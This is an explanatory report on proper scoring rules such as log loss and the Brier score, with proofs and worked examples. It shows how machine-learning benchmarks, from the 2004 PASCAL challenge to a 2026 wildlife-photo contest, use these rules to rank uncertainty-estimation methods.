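# How machine-learning benchmarks use proper scoring rules to rank uncertainty methods

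## What a proper scoring rule is

A scoring rule is a function that grades a probability forecast against the outcome that occurred. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best average grade by reporting the true probabilities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to meteorology. Economists use proper scoring rules to elicit people's beliefs, and machine-learning researchers use them to compare models that attach probabilities to their predictions. These researchers mostly use log loss and the Brier score. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, which is coded as 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for each of the others.

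Proper scoring rules are needed because a test set records what happened in each case but not how likely it was. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. If it rains, the true probability may have been 70%, but it may also have been 95%. If it stays dry, 70% may still have been right, since an event with that probability fails to occur three times in ten. One case cannot show whether the prediction was right, so any check has to pool many cases, and some ways of pooling them favour models that misstate their uncertainty.

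### What a model reports, and why it is unsure

A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible outcomes for one input. For example, a photo classifier might report cat 0.7, dog 0.2, fox 0.1. The term comes from Bayesian statistics. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2024) explains that Bayesian forecasters average over many plausible settings of a model's parameters instead of trusting a single estimate. Confidence is a single number, the model's probability that its chosen answer is correct. The common practice is to use the model's largest probability, so if the photo classifier answers "cat", its confidence is 0.7.

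Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at confidence 0.8 are correct. This is a property of groups of answers, not of single answers. For example, a model might give a hundred answers at confidence 0.8, of which fifty have a 0.6 chance of being correct and fifty are certain to be correct. On average, 80% of the hundred are correct, so the model is calibrated, but 0.8 is the wrong probability for every answer.

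*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates two reasons a model can be unsure. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, so even a perfect model would have it. For example, a partly hidden handwritten number could equally well be 41 or 11, and more training examples would not help because the missing strokes are not in the picture. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge and could shrink with more data. A self-driving car that learned mostly from daylight video has this uncertainty when it drives at night. Both kinds make a correct answer less likely, and how to separate them within one prediction is still an open research problem.

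The test set gives the hidden number one label, say 41. The best possible model assigns probability 0.5 to 41 and 0.5 to 11, so on this case it will look worse than a model that assigns probability 1 to 41. A sensible scoring rule must still give the best model the better average score over many such cases.

### The definition

Write Q for the predictive distribution that a model reports, A for the true distribution, and y for the outcome. A scoring rule S turns the report and the outcome into a number, S(Q, y). Its expected value is the average of that number when outcomes follow A. With finitely many outcomes, where outcome k has true probability a_k, this is

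S(Q, A) = Σ a_k S(Q, k).

Let S(Q, A) be the expected score of a report Q when outcomes follow the distribution A, where lower scores are better. A scoring rule is proper if S(A, A) ≤ S(Q, A) for every Q and A, so no report has a better expected score than A itself. It is strictly proper if the two are equal only when Q = A, so every other report has a worse expected score.

Mucsányi and colleagues motivate the definition with a payment scheme. Someone pays people for rain forecasts and wants each to report the real probability, A, knowing that they care only about the money. The forecasters do not know A, but each has a belief about it. Replacing A with that belief in the same inequality shows that each forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting what they believe.

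Papers use different sign conventions for scores. This report treats scores as losses, so lower is better, and Waghmare and Ziegel report that most recent work does the same. In the reward convention, higher is better and the inequality is reversed. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), which became the most influential treatment of the subject, uses the reward convention, as does the textbook by Mucsányi and colleagues. Comparing tables from two papers therefore requires first checking which convention each one uses.

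Benchmarks need strictly proper rules because a rule that is only proper can give honest and dishonest forecasts the same expected score. Gneiting and Raftery class the error rate as proper but not strictly proper. It counts 1 when the class with the highest probability fails to occur and 0 when it occurs. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, the best prediction is rain, which is wrong 30% of the time. Reported probabilities of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all count as predicting rain, so they all have the same 30% error rate.

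The definition also applies to a benchmark with many inputs, each with its own true distribution of outcomes. Under a strictly proper rule, a model achieves the lowest possible expected loss over random pairs of input and outcome only by reporting the true distribution for practically every input. *Proper scoring rules* (Ziegel, 2025) compares this to ordinary regression, where minimising expected squared error recovers the average outcome for each input rather than the whole distribution.

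### Two proofs and a counterexample

Take a binary event with true probability a, and let q be the probability that the model reports. Log loss is −log q if the event occurs and −log(1 − q) if it does not, so its expected value is

−a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q).

If a lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of the expected loss in q is −a/q + (1 − a)/(1 − q). Setting the slope to zero gives a(1 − q) = q(1 − a), which simplifies to q = a. The second derivative, a/q² + (1 − a)/(1 − q)², is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum. If the event is certain, the expected loss is −log q, which reaches its minimum, zero, at q = 1. If the event is impossible, the expected loss is −log(1 − q), which reaches its minimum, zero, at q = 0. The expected loss is therefore lowest only when q = a, which makes log loss strictly proper.

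The Brier score needs no calculus. For a binary event it is (q − y)², with y = 1 if the event occurs and y = 0 if it does not. (The multi-class formula adds up the squared gaps for both classes, which doubles every value and changes no comparison.) The expected value is

a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² − 2aq + a = (q − a)² + a(1 − a).

The reported probability affects the expected score only through (q − a)², which is zero when q = a and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore also strictly proper.

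Absolute error, |q − y|, measures the distance between forecast and outcome, but it is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q, or a + (1 − 2a)q. This is linear in q, so unless a = 0.5, its minimum is at q = 0 or q = 1. At a = 0.7 the expected error is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so a forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is 70% minimizes expected error by forecasting 100%. The table gives the expected losses at a = 0.7, with natural logarithms.

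| Report q | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Minimising absolute error yields the median of the outcomes, as Tyralis and Papacharalampous note, and the median of seven 1s and three 0s is 1, so the rule favours a forecast of 1 over 0.7. This failure is easy to miss because the same rule can be expressed in a way that sounds reasonable. For a binary event, |q − y| is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, so minimising it is the same as maximising the average probability on the correct answer, which sounds like a good thing to report. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and show that it is also improper for predictions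 of numerical quantities, because it encourages forecasters to put too much probability on whatever they think most likely.

According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier introduced the quadratic score in 1950 as a rule under which forecasters could not gain by being dishonest, and McCarthy stated the general property in 1956. The logarithmic score goes back to Good in 1952. In 1971, Savage connected proper scores to the theory of subjective probability and characterised them for finitely many outcomes. In the 2007 journal version of their paper, Gneiting and Raftery characterised them for outcomes of any kind.

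### Entropy plus divergence

The characterisation rests on a simple identity. For any proper rule, the expected loss splits into two parts:

S(Q, A) = H(A) + d(Q, A).

The entropy, H(A) = S(A, A), is the expected loss of a forecaster who reports the true distribution A. The divergence, d(Q, A) = S(Q, A) − S(A, A), is the extra expected loss from reporting Q instead. A scoring rule is proper if the divergence is never negative, and strictly proper if it is also zero only when Q = A.

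For log loss, the entropy is Shannon entropy, −Σ a_k log a_k, and the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ a_k log(a_k/q_k), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the multi-class Brier score, the entropy is the quadratic entropy, 1 − Σ a_k², and the divergence is the squared distance, Σ (q_k − a_k)². In the single-number form for a binary event, these become a(1 − a) and (q − a)², as the proof above showed. If the true probability is 0.7 and the reported probability is 0.9, the expected log loss of 0.765 is 0.611 of entropy plus 0.154 of divergence, and the expected Brier score of 0.25 is 0.21 of entropy plus 0.04 of divergence.

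Unlike an everyday distance, a divergence can change when the truth and the report are swapped. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.154 when the truth is 0.7 and the report is 0.9, but 0.116 when the truth is 0.9 and the report is 0.7. The Brier divergence is 0.04 in both cases.

In the binary case, properness can be seen on a plot of the entropy H(a) against a. For both log loss and the Brier score, the curve is zero at both ends, where the outcome is certain, and highest at 0.5. The tangent to the curve at the reported q has a height at the true a equal to the expected loss. The height of the curve there is the entropy, and the gap between the two is the divergence. Because the curve bends downward, the tangent never passes below it, so reporting the true a minimizes the expected loss, which makes the rule proper. Any curve that bends downward yields a proper rule, so there are infinitely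 many of them. The entropy for the error rate is shaped like a tent, with two straight sides. All reports on the same side of 0.5 share one tangent, which is why the error rate is the same for reports of 0.51 and 0.99.

The entropy is the lowest possible expected loss. It depends only on the true distribution, so improving the model cannot lower it, and it cannot be measured from a benchmark with one label per input. An average log loss of 0.611 could come from a perfect forecaster of events with probability 0.7, or from a poor model that gives about 0.54 to outcomes that were certain to happen. Some data sets allow an estimate of the entropy. In CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, between 47 and 63 people labelled each image, and the spread of their answers shows roughly how ambiguous the image is to human viewers.

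A benchmark can measure the difference between two methods on the same cases, because the floor is the same for both and cancels. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparisons across different sets of cases mix up the skill of the forecaster with the difficulty of the cases. Atmospheric scientists try to correct for this with skill scores, which rescale the average score so that 0 marks a reference forecast, usually the long-run local record, and 1 marks an ideal forecast. But a skill score is generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. For skill scores based on the Brier score, at least, the gain from dishonest reports becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

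### What properness leaves open

A small test set can rank the wrong method first even under a proper score, because properness concerns expected loss and a test set gives only the average loss over its cases. Suppose again that events have a true probability of 0.7, and that an honest forecaster reports 0.7 while an overconfident one always reports 0.9. On a single case, the overconfident forecaster gets the better Brier score if the event occurs, which happens 70% of the time. Over ten independent cases, he has the better average score if at least nine events occur, which has a probability of about 15%. Over a hundred cases, his chance of having the better average is about 1%.

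Finite data cause more trouble in training than in testing. A flexible model that minimises log loss on its training set learns the frequencies in that set. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that it can overfit them and then be confidently wrong on new inputs. Strictly proper rules also differ in how well they work as training objectives. The same textbook compares ordinary log loss with a variant that scores only the confidence in the model's top answer; both are strictly proper for whether that answer is correct. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, a small network did equally well with either. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class photo set behind CIFAR-10H, it reached about 67% accuracy with ordinary log loss and 54% on average with the variant, even after tuning. This is a small demonstration with one kind of network, but it shows that two losses with the same ideal solution can differ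 in how easy they are to optimise.

Even unlimited data cannot fix a misspecified model, one whose possible reports do not include the truth. The usual example is a linear classifier on data with a curved boundary. The proofs show that the minimum is at q = a, but not which report is best when the model cannot report a. Suppose the true probability is 0.71 and a model can report only 0.5 or 0.9. The nearer report, 0.9, has the better expected Brier score, but 0.5 has the better expected log loss. Both rules are strictly proper, yet they rank the two reports differently however much data there is.

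Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on, also limits the guarantee. The score remains proper, because the best report on the new data is still the true probability there. But even a model that learned the old probabilities perfectly can score worse than necessary on the new data. If an event used to occur 70% of the time and now occurs 40% of the time, reporting 0.7 was once ideal but now gives an expected Brier score 0.09 higher (worse) than reporting 0.4. Nobody could have detected this problem from the training loss.

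## How a benchmark turns a model's output into a score

A benchmark for uncertainty methods trains each method on the same data, runs it on the same test cases and averages a score over those cases. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) defines each of its benchmarks by a base model, a training data set and a list of measures. The base model is a network architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of the layers. All the methods use the same architecture so that a better score comes from the method rather than from a bigger or newer network.

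### Training the methods

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a comparison that shows the steps. For CIFAR-10 they took a 20-layer ResNet, a common type of image classifier, and applied seven methods to it:

- The vanilla method trains one network and uses its probabilities as they are.
- Temperature scaling divides that network's raw outputs by one number, fitted on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities.
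- An ensemble trains ten networks on the same data from different random starting points.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network during testing as well as training, so each run on the same image gives a different prediction.
- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a distribution over the network's parameters and draws new parameters from it for each prediction.
- Last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI do the same for the final layer only, which is cheaper.

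Methods cannot always share exactly the same architecture. SVI is hard to apply to deep ResNets, so Ovadia and colleagues replaced some layers, removed a normalisation step and changed the activation function for that method. An ensemble of ten also has ten times as many parameters as one network. To check whether size alone explained the ensemble's results, they trained vanilla and dropout networks with twice as many filters, the pattern detectors in each layer. Under medium and strong shifts, the larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the smaller ones. This is only a partial check, because doubling the filters roughly quadruples the parameters rather than multiplying them by ten.

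Benchmarks also need a score for tuning each method's settings, such as the learning rate. For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues chose the settings with the best log loss on 10,000 held-out images. They preferred log loss to accuracy because log loss is a proper scoring rule. Accuracy is also proper, but not strictly proper. In their benchmark on eye photographs of diabetic patients, Nado and colleagues instead chose settings by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones. A method tuned this way may have a poor log loss even if other settings would have given it a good one.

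### Averaging the predictions

The vanilla method gives one predictive distribution per image, but an ensemble of ten networks gives ten, and Ovadia and colleagues drew 128 samples per image for dropout and SVI on CIFAR-10. The benchmark averages the probabilities for each class and scores the average. If two networks give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, which has a log loss of 0.511. Averaging the two networks' separate losses instead gives 0.655. Under both log loss and the Brier score, the loss of the averaged forecast is never higher than the average loss of its members, because both losses are convex functions of the forecast. It can still be higher than the loss of the best member, which is 0.105 here.

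Researchers often train each method several times with different random seeds, the numbers that set the starting parameters and the order of the training data. They then average the scores to estimate how well the method does in a typical run. Averaging the probabilities instead would turn the runs into an ensemble, which is a different method. For a ten-member ensemble, each run requires training ten networks, so five runs require fifty.

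### Averaging the scores

For each test case, log loss uses only the probability the model gave the true class, while the multi-class Brier score uses the whole predictive distribution. The benchmark then takes the mean over all cases. Mucsányi and colleagues interpret a mean log loss by reversing its sign and taking the exponential, which gives roughly the average probability on the correct class. More exactly, it gives the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a mean log loss of 0.693 corresponds to 0.5. A single probability of zero on a true class makes the mean log loss infinite. In the slides for the Technical University of Denmark's *Predictive Uncertainty Challenge 2026* (2026), a student contest on wildlife photographs, the organisers therefore tell entrants to replace zeros with small positive values and rescale.

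Some researchers compute the Brier score by adding up the squared gaps over all classes, which gives a score between 0 and 2, and others divide that sum by the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the same predictions can have a Brier score of 0.3 in one paper and 0.0003 in another. The formula in Ovadia and colleagues' paper divides by the number of classes, which would cap the score at 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 results go up to 0.747, so their tables evidently contain the undivided sum.

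The mean gives each test case equal weight, so common classes and conditions affect the score most. In the Danish contest, a few species make up most of the photographs. About 60% of the images used for the live leaderboard come from camera locations that also appear in the training data, and 40% come from new ones. A method that does well only at familiar locations could lead on this mixture but fall behind if the proportions were reversed. The organisers therefore advise entrants to compare results for the two groups on the validation data.

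To test methods under distribution shift, Ovadia and colleagues repeated the scoring on 80 altered versions of the test images, made by applying 16 kinds of alteration, such as blur, at five strengths each. The labels stay the same because the alterations don't change what object is in the image. They reported the median and quartiles of each score over the altered versions. They also ran the CIFAR-10 models on photographs of house numbers. None of the ten classes is correct for these, so neither log loss nor the Brier score can be computed. They instead compared the confidence of each method's predictions, reasoning that a good method should have low confidence on such images.

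### Which event to score

A benchmark can score two different predictions from the same image classifier. Label scoring compares the probabilities the model gave to the classes with the image's true class. Correctness scoring uses only the model's confidence in its top answer and compares it with whether that answer is right.

Mucsányi and colleagues show that the two approaches give the same log loss when there are two classes. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7, so it predicts rain with confidence 0.7. If it rains, the prediction is correct, and both the label loss and the correctness loss are −log 0.7. If it stays dry, the label loss is −log 0.3 because the model gave dry weather a probability of 0.3. The prediction is wrong, so the correctness loss is −log(1 − 0.7), which is also −log 0.3. Training a two-class model with ordinary log loss therefore also trains its confidence.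 The Brier scores also agree, apart from the factor of two in the multi-class formula.

With three or more classes, the scores can differ. Write f_k for the probability of class k, y for the true class and c for the confidence, which is the largest of the f_k. If the top answer is right, then c = f_y and both log losses are −log f_y. If it is wrong, the correctness loss is −log(1 − c), where 1 − c is the total probability of all classes except the top one. The true class is among these, so f_y is at most 1 − c, and

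−log(1 − c) ≤ −log f_y.

The correctness log loss is therefore never higher than the label log loss. On a wrong answer, the two are equal only if the model gave all its remaining probability to the true class.

The same holds for the Brier score. The correctness version is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. The label version is

(1 − f_y)² + Σ f_k², with the sum over every class except y.

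If the answer is right, the first term in the sum is (1 − c)². If it is wrong, one of the terms is c². No term is negative, so the label version is at least as high in both cases.

Suppose two models classify a photograph of a dog as cat, dog or fox. One assigns the three classes probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the other (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Both wrongly predict "cat" with confidence 0.6.

| Score | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |
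|---|---|---|
| Correctness log loss | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Correctness Brier score | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Multi-class log loss | 1.204 | 2.303 |
| Multi-class Brier score | 0.86 | 1.26 |

Correctness scoring gives these two predictions the same score because it does not depend on how the remaining 0.4 is divided. Both multi-class scores are better for the model that gave the dog 0.3.

Correctness scoring has a more serious weakness when models give different answers. It is proper for the confidence in a given answer, but it does not encourage the model to choose a good answer. In a ten-class problem, an image might be a cat with probability 0.8 and a dog with probability 0.2. A model that reports these probabilities has an expected correctness log loss of 0.500. A second model gives 0.11 to "truck" and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes. Its answer is always wrong, but its correctness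 log loss is only 0.117 because its confidence is so low. The label log loss reverses the ranking, at 0.500 for the first model and 2.314 for the second. This cannot happen with two classes, because the top answer always has a confidence of at least 0.5. Correctness scores are therefore safest for comparing methods that give the same answers, and otherwise need to appear alongside accuracy.

This may help explain the textbook's CIFAR-10 experiment, where training with correctness log loss gave a much less accurate network than training with label log loss. Mucsányi and colleagues treat the two losses as having the same solutions and attribute the difference to a noisier loss surface. The solutions do match if every image has one certain label, but the losses can move in opposite directions during training. An untrained ten-class network is right about 10% of the time with a confidence of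 about 0.1, so its correctness loss is about 0.325. If it learned to be right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, its correctness loss would rise to 0.693, while its label loss would fall. Mucsányi and colleagues do not test this explanation. The network trained with label loss also had better log loss and Brier scores, although the other network had a very slightly better ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

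Correctness scoring suits cases where someone sees only the top answer and must decide whether to trust it. For example, an ecologist might accept the species labels a model is confident about and check the rest by hand. Label scoring suits cases where the probabilities of the other classes also affect the decision. If a model's top diagnosis is a cold with probability 0.6, a doctor needs to know whether the remaining 0.4 is on flu or meningitis.

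*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) builds measures of uncertainty from scoring rules and tests them in selective prediction, where a model answers only when its uncertainty is low enough. It shows that the scoring rule should ideally match the loss the user cares about. If the user only counts errors, for example, the model should abstain on the cases where its top answer is most likely to be wrong.

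### How benchmarks adopted log loss and the Brier score

*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) describes an early contest run by the PASCAL research network. Twenty groups entered before the December 2004 deadline and competed on two classification and three regression data sets. The organisers used traditional losses for single best guesses and added losses for probabilistic predictions, because a model's designer may not know how harmful its errors will be. For example, a model may detect calcification on a mammogram, but whether to operate depends on the patient. Machine-learning researchers had not yet agreed on how to evaluate probabilistic predictions.

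Log loss also had early critics. *Prediction Competitions*, a post on the blog hunch.net, objected to its use in a separate contest on atmospheric data run by Gavin Cawley, because log loss can be infinite and so its average may not converge as the number of test cases grows. The post also described that contest's test sets, of 1,000 to 7,000 examples, as rather small.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used proper scores for both training and testing. They proposed training several networks, five by default, with a proper scoring rule and averaging their probabilities. They also tried adding training examples slightly altered to mislead the network, which helped on some data sets. They tested both classification and regression with log loss, which they describe as a popular proper score that depends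 on the predicted uncertainty. For classification they added accuracy and the Brier score, which they also call proper, but they gave no separate reason for reporting both proper scores.

Their largest test used ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their published Brier scores are divided by the number of classes, so the scores below are the published values multiplied by 1,000.

| Networks in the ensemble | Error rate | Log loss | Brier score |
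|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

Going from one network to ten raised the geometric mean probability on the true class from 0.38 to 0.45. Five networks achieved about 88% of the improvement on all three measures. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues take the lower log loss and Brier score as evidence of better uncertainty estimates. But the ensembles also misclassified fewer examples, which improves both scores, so the scores do not show how much of the gain came from better-calibrated probabilities.

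In a regression test on yacht data, the ensemble's best guesses had a larger typical error than dropout's (1.58 against 1.11), but the ensemble had a better log loss (1.18 against 1.55) because its predictive distributions gave more probability density to the outcomes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who ran the test, attribute such cases to training the ensemble on log loss rather than squared error.

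Ovadia and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to distribution shift. They report both log loss and the Brier score, which they describe as proper and commonly used. They warn that log loss can overemphasize very small probabilities, citing the chapter on the 2004 contest, and that the Brier score is not sensitive enough to the probabilities of rare events. For example, raising a forecast from 0.001 to 0.01 hardly changes the Brier score. They also report ECE because it is popular and intuitive, though they note that it is not proper. A model that gives every image the same probabilities, equal to the overall class frequencies, can get a perfect ECE without being useful.

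Their first experiment, on handwritten digits, shows why accuracy was not enough. As they rotated or moved the digits further, accuracy fell for every method and stayed similar across methods, but the Brier scores diverged. SVI was the least accurate method on the normal test set but had the best Brier score under strong shifts. The ranking differed on the larger image sets, where ensembles did best. The table shows the median scores over the 80 altered versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ovadia and colleagues did not report full SVI on ImageNet, where they had difficulty getting it to work.

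| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet Brier | ImageNet log loss | ImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.425 | 1.120 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 2.912 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.871 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 2.837 | 0.072 |
| Ensemble | 0.299 | 0.653 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 2.446 | 0.032 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.771 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 3.046 | 0.043 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 1.086 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 2.858 | 0.071 |
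| SVI | 0.363 | 0.823 | 0.064 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.431 | 1.158 | 0.135 | 0.766 | 3.504 | 0.106 |

On CIFAR-10, log loss and the Brier score rank all seven methods in the same order. On ImageNet, they differ only in whether temperature scaling or last-layer dropout comes second. ECE ranks dropout second of six on ImageNet, but both proper scores rank it fifth, behind the vanilla network. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling and the last-layer methods, but on ImageNet these medians support that conclusion only for ECE.

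The two proper scores gave more conflicting rankings on Criteo, a set of 37 million online advertisements labelled by whether a user clicked. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by randomly replacing some of the categories that describe each case. Last-layer SVI had a worse median Brier score than the vanilla network (0.396 against 0.385) but a better log loss (0.633 against 0.788), so which method ranked higher depended on the score. Temperature scaling made the vanilla network worse on both scores because its single parameter had been set using unshifted data and no longer suited the shifted data.

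Nado and colleagues wanted to make such comparisons easier to repeat. Differences in code and tuning can make a new method look better than a simpler one, and they cite reviews in which the simpler method often won after careful tuning. Their library contains 83 baselines covering 19 methods on nine benchmarks, with results over multiple seeds and at least five measures for each task. The measures they describe include accuracy, calibration error, selective prediction and running time. Their ImageNet example plots accuracy and ECE for eight baselines on normal and shifted images, but not log loss or the Brier score. They left out the plot's legend so that readers would not use it to pick a winner.

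OATML's *Introducing the Shifts Challenge* (2021) describes a contest that ranked methods by retention curves instead. OATML, a machine-learning group at the University of Oxford, wanted a single measure of both robustness to shift and the quality of uncertainty estimates. A retention curve plots a model's error against the share of cases left after removing those with the highest estimated uncertainty. The organisers computed the curves on familiar and shifted data together, so a model scores better if it assigns higher uncertainty to the shifted cases it gets wrong.

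### Scores in current use

In the Danish contest of August 2026, teams classify photographs from motion-triggered cameras into 57 species classes. The organisers rank them on both proper scores, log loss and the Brier score, as well as on ECE and AUROC. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The leaderboard also shows accuracy, which does not count towards the result. The organisers include the Brier score alongside log loss because it has an upper limit, so one very bad prediction cannot dominate the average. They add ECE to check calibration alone and AUROC to check only the order of the confidences. The contest is a teaching exercise with 15 planned teams, so it is weak evidence of how vision benchmarks generally work today.

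To combine the four scores, the organisers use a Borda count: they rank the teams on each score, turn the ranks into points and add them up. In their made-up example with three teams, first place on a score earns two points, second place one and third place none. Team A has the best AUROC but comes last on the other three scores, so it finishes last overall with two points. The method avoids comparing scores in different units, but it ignores the size of the gaps between teams, and a team's total depends on who else enters. Log loss and the Brier score often rank methods similarly, as they did on CIFAR-10, so a team that does well on one often earns points for both. The total is not a proper score, even though log loss and the Brier score are, so a team could sometimes gain by misreporting its probabilities.

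Software libraries also affect which scores researchers report, because a measure included in the code takes little effort to add. *Evaluation of Predictive Uncertainty*, from the documentation for the uncertainty-methods library Lightning UQ Box, lists log loss for numerical predictions, alongside a quoted warning from Ovadia and colleagues about small probabilities. It also lists CRPS, a proper score that compares the predicted cumulative distribution with the observed value.

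## How log loss and the Brier score penalise errors

Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, but they penalise wrong probabilities differently. The difference is largest when the model gave a very low probability to the outcome that occurred. The table gives the loss on one case with two possible outcomes, using natural logarithms and the single-number form of the Brier score, (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred.

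| Probability of the actual outcome | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.9801 |
| 0.000001 | 13.816 | 0.999998 |

Lowering the probability assigned to the true outcome from 0.01 to 0.000001 triples the log loss but raises the Brier score by only 2%. Log loss rises by 2.303 each time that probability falls tenfold. For a binary outcome, the Brier score cannot exceed 1, and a probability of 0.1 already gives a score of 0.81.

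### Locality, bits and bets

A scoring rule is local if the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With two outcomes, every rule is local, because one probability fixes the other. With three or more, log loss is the only strictly proper local rule, apart from rescaled or shifted versions of it. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, credits the proof to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who assumed that the loss is a differentiable function of the probability. McCutcheon shows that the result holds without this assumption.

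Suppose the loss is f(q_k) when outcome k occurs, where q_k is the reported probability of k and a_k is the true one. The expected loss is then Σ a_k f(q_k). Because the reported probabilities must add up to 1, a forecaster can change them only by moving probability between outcomes. At the best report, moving a tiny amount between any two outcomes must leave the expected loss unchanged, so a_k f′(q_k) must be the same for every outcome. If the rule is proper, the best report is the truth, so a_k f′(a_k) is the same for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, any two of the true probabilities can be any positive numbers that add up to less than 1, so a f′(a) must equal a single constant for every a. Writing that constant as −c gives f′(a) = −c/a, so f(a) is −c log a plus a constant. With two outcomes, the condition only links a to 1 − a, and the Brier score's (1 − a)² also satisfies it.

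A model's total log loss over independent cases is the negative log of the probability it gave to the whole set of outcomes. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to what happened in three independent cases. The product of these probabilities is 0.1, and the losses of 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223 add up to 2.303, or −log 0.1. Statisticians call the probability given to the whole set of outcomes the likelihood, so ranking methods by total log loss is the same as ranking them by likelihood.

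Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, points out that log loss is the same whether someone forecasts two independent events separately or together. If both events occur, separate forecasts of 0.8 and 0.5 have a total log loss of 0.916, and so does a single forecast of 0.4 that both will occur. The Brier score, however, is 0.29 in total for the separate forecasts and 0.36 for the joint one.

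Log loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. The loss is one bit if the forecast probability of the observed outcome was 1/2, and three bits if it was 1/8. Dividing a log loss calculated with natural logarithms by 0.693 converts it to bits.

Log loss can also measure relative betting returns. Suppose two gamblers get the same odds and bet all their money in every round, dividing it among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. If one gave 0.9 to the outcome that occurs and the other gave 0.5, the first gambler's wealth is multiplied by a factor 1.8 times as large as the second's. The natural logarithm of 1.8, about 0.588, is the gap between their log losses in that round. The gaps add up over the rounds, so if both start with the same amount, the gambler with the lower total log loss ends up richer. A gambler who puts nothing on the outcome that occurs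 has an infinite log loss, loses everything and cannot bet again.

### Clipping

Because log loss has no upper limit, a few cases can contribute a large part of the total. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.7 in 99 cases and 10⁻⁶ in one. The bad case accounts for 28% of the total log loss and 10% of the total Brier score. If the model gave the true class a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ in that case, it would account for 49% of the log loss but still 10% of the Brier score.

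Log loss is infinite if a model gives the true class a probability of zero, so researchers often clip probabilities, raising very small ones to a fixed floor before taking the logarithm. The penalty for a zero is then 34.5 with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, 13.8 with 10⁻⁶ and 4.6 with 0.01. If a model gives the true class a probability of zero in 1% of cases, those cases add 0.345 to its mean log loss with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, but 0.138 with a floor of 10⁻⁶. Researchers who use different floors can therefore report different log losses for identical predictions.

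*RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The paper compares methods that replace a large collection of decision trees with a short list of if-then rules, each with its own class probabilities. An older method, RuleCOSI+, takes these probabilities from the frequencies in the training data. If all five training cases covered by a rule belong to one class, that class gets a probability of 1 and every other class gets zero. More than 70% of RuleCOSI+'s rules gave their class a probability of exactly 1. The new method, RCProb, smooths the frequencies so that small samples do not produce such certainty. A common form of smoothing adds one imaginary case of each class, which with two classes turns five out of five into six out of seven, or 0.86.

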